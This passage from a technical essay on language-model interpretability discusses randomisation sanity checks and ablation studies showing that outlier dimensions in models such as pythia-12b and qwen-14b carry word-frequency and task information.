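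The paper argues that no such artifacts can remain if the randomisation replaces all the weights. This is true only of artifacts that also occur in random networks. If random networks have no massive activations, SAE latents that together reconstruct one could pass the test, even though those latents often don't recur in another run.

The choice of random network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that randomized copies with the trained model's weight scale resembled it more closely than its own starting weights did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) examines a similar test for maps of the pixels that influence an image classifier. It treats whether the model is trained or random as a cause whose effect other factors can confound. In a modified test on purpose-built tasks, two mapping methods, guided and ordinary backpropagation, did equally well.

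### When the outlier is the content

Outlier dimensions can pass these checks with a different verdict from massive activations, so deleting them can remove information that the model uses.

Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of qwen-14b lowered next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing 38 random channels changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without the outlier dimensions, the model also predicted 11,233 different words instead of 8,171, because its predictions were less skewed towards the most frequent ones. In pythia-12b, 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the scores of certain frequent words as the other 5,084 channels combined. Zeroing those 36 dimensions lowered the correlation between a word's frequency in ordinary text and how often the model predicts it from 0.70 to 0.53.

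The random channels were not matched for magnitude, but magnitude alone can't explain the damage, because opt-13b has even more extreme outlier dimensions and lost almost no accuracy without them. More importantly, Macocco and colleagues removed the outlier dimensions only by setting them to zero. If pythia-12b regained its accuracy with these dimensions set to their means instead, they would mainly supply a constant preference for frequent words. If it didn't, the model would depend on how they vary from text to text. The dimensions are useful to the model in either case.

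An outlier dimension can also contain enough information to perform a particular task. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Applying a cut-off to just the highest-variance dimension was as accurate as using the full model, at 91.4%. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same method scored 47.7%, compared with 71.9% for the full model. BERT's highest-variance dimension did poorly on the question task, but its fifth-highest was within 0.6% of the full model. Accuracy generally rose with a dimension's variance, so a fair control for an outlier dimension is another dimension with similar variance, not a random one.

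*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) had already linked outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occur in the training data. But the effect of deleting these dimensions differs between models. According to Macocco and colleagues, BERT predicted more frequent words after the deletion in the 2022 paper, the opposite of what happened in most of their own models. They suggest that the different architectures and definitions of an outlier dimension may explain the conflict.
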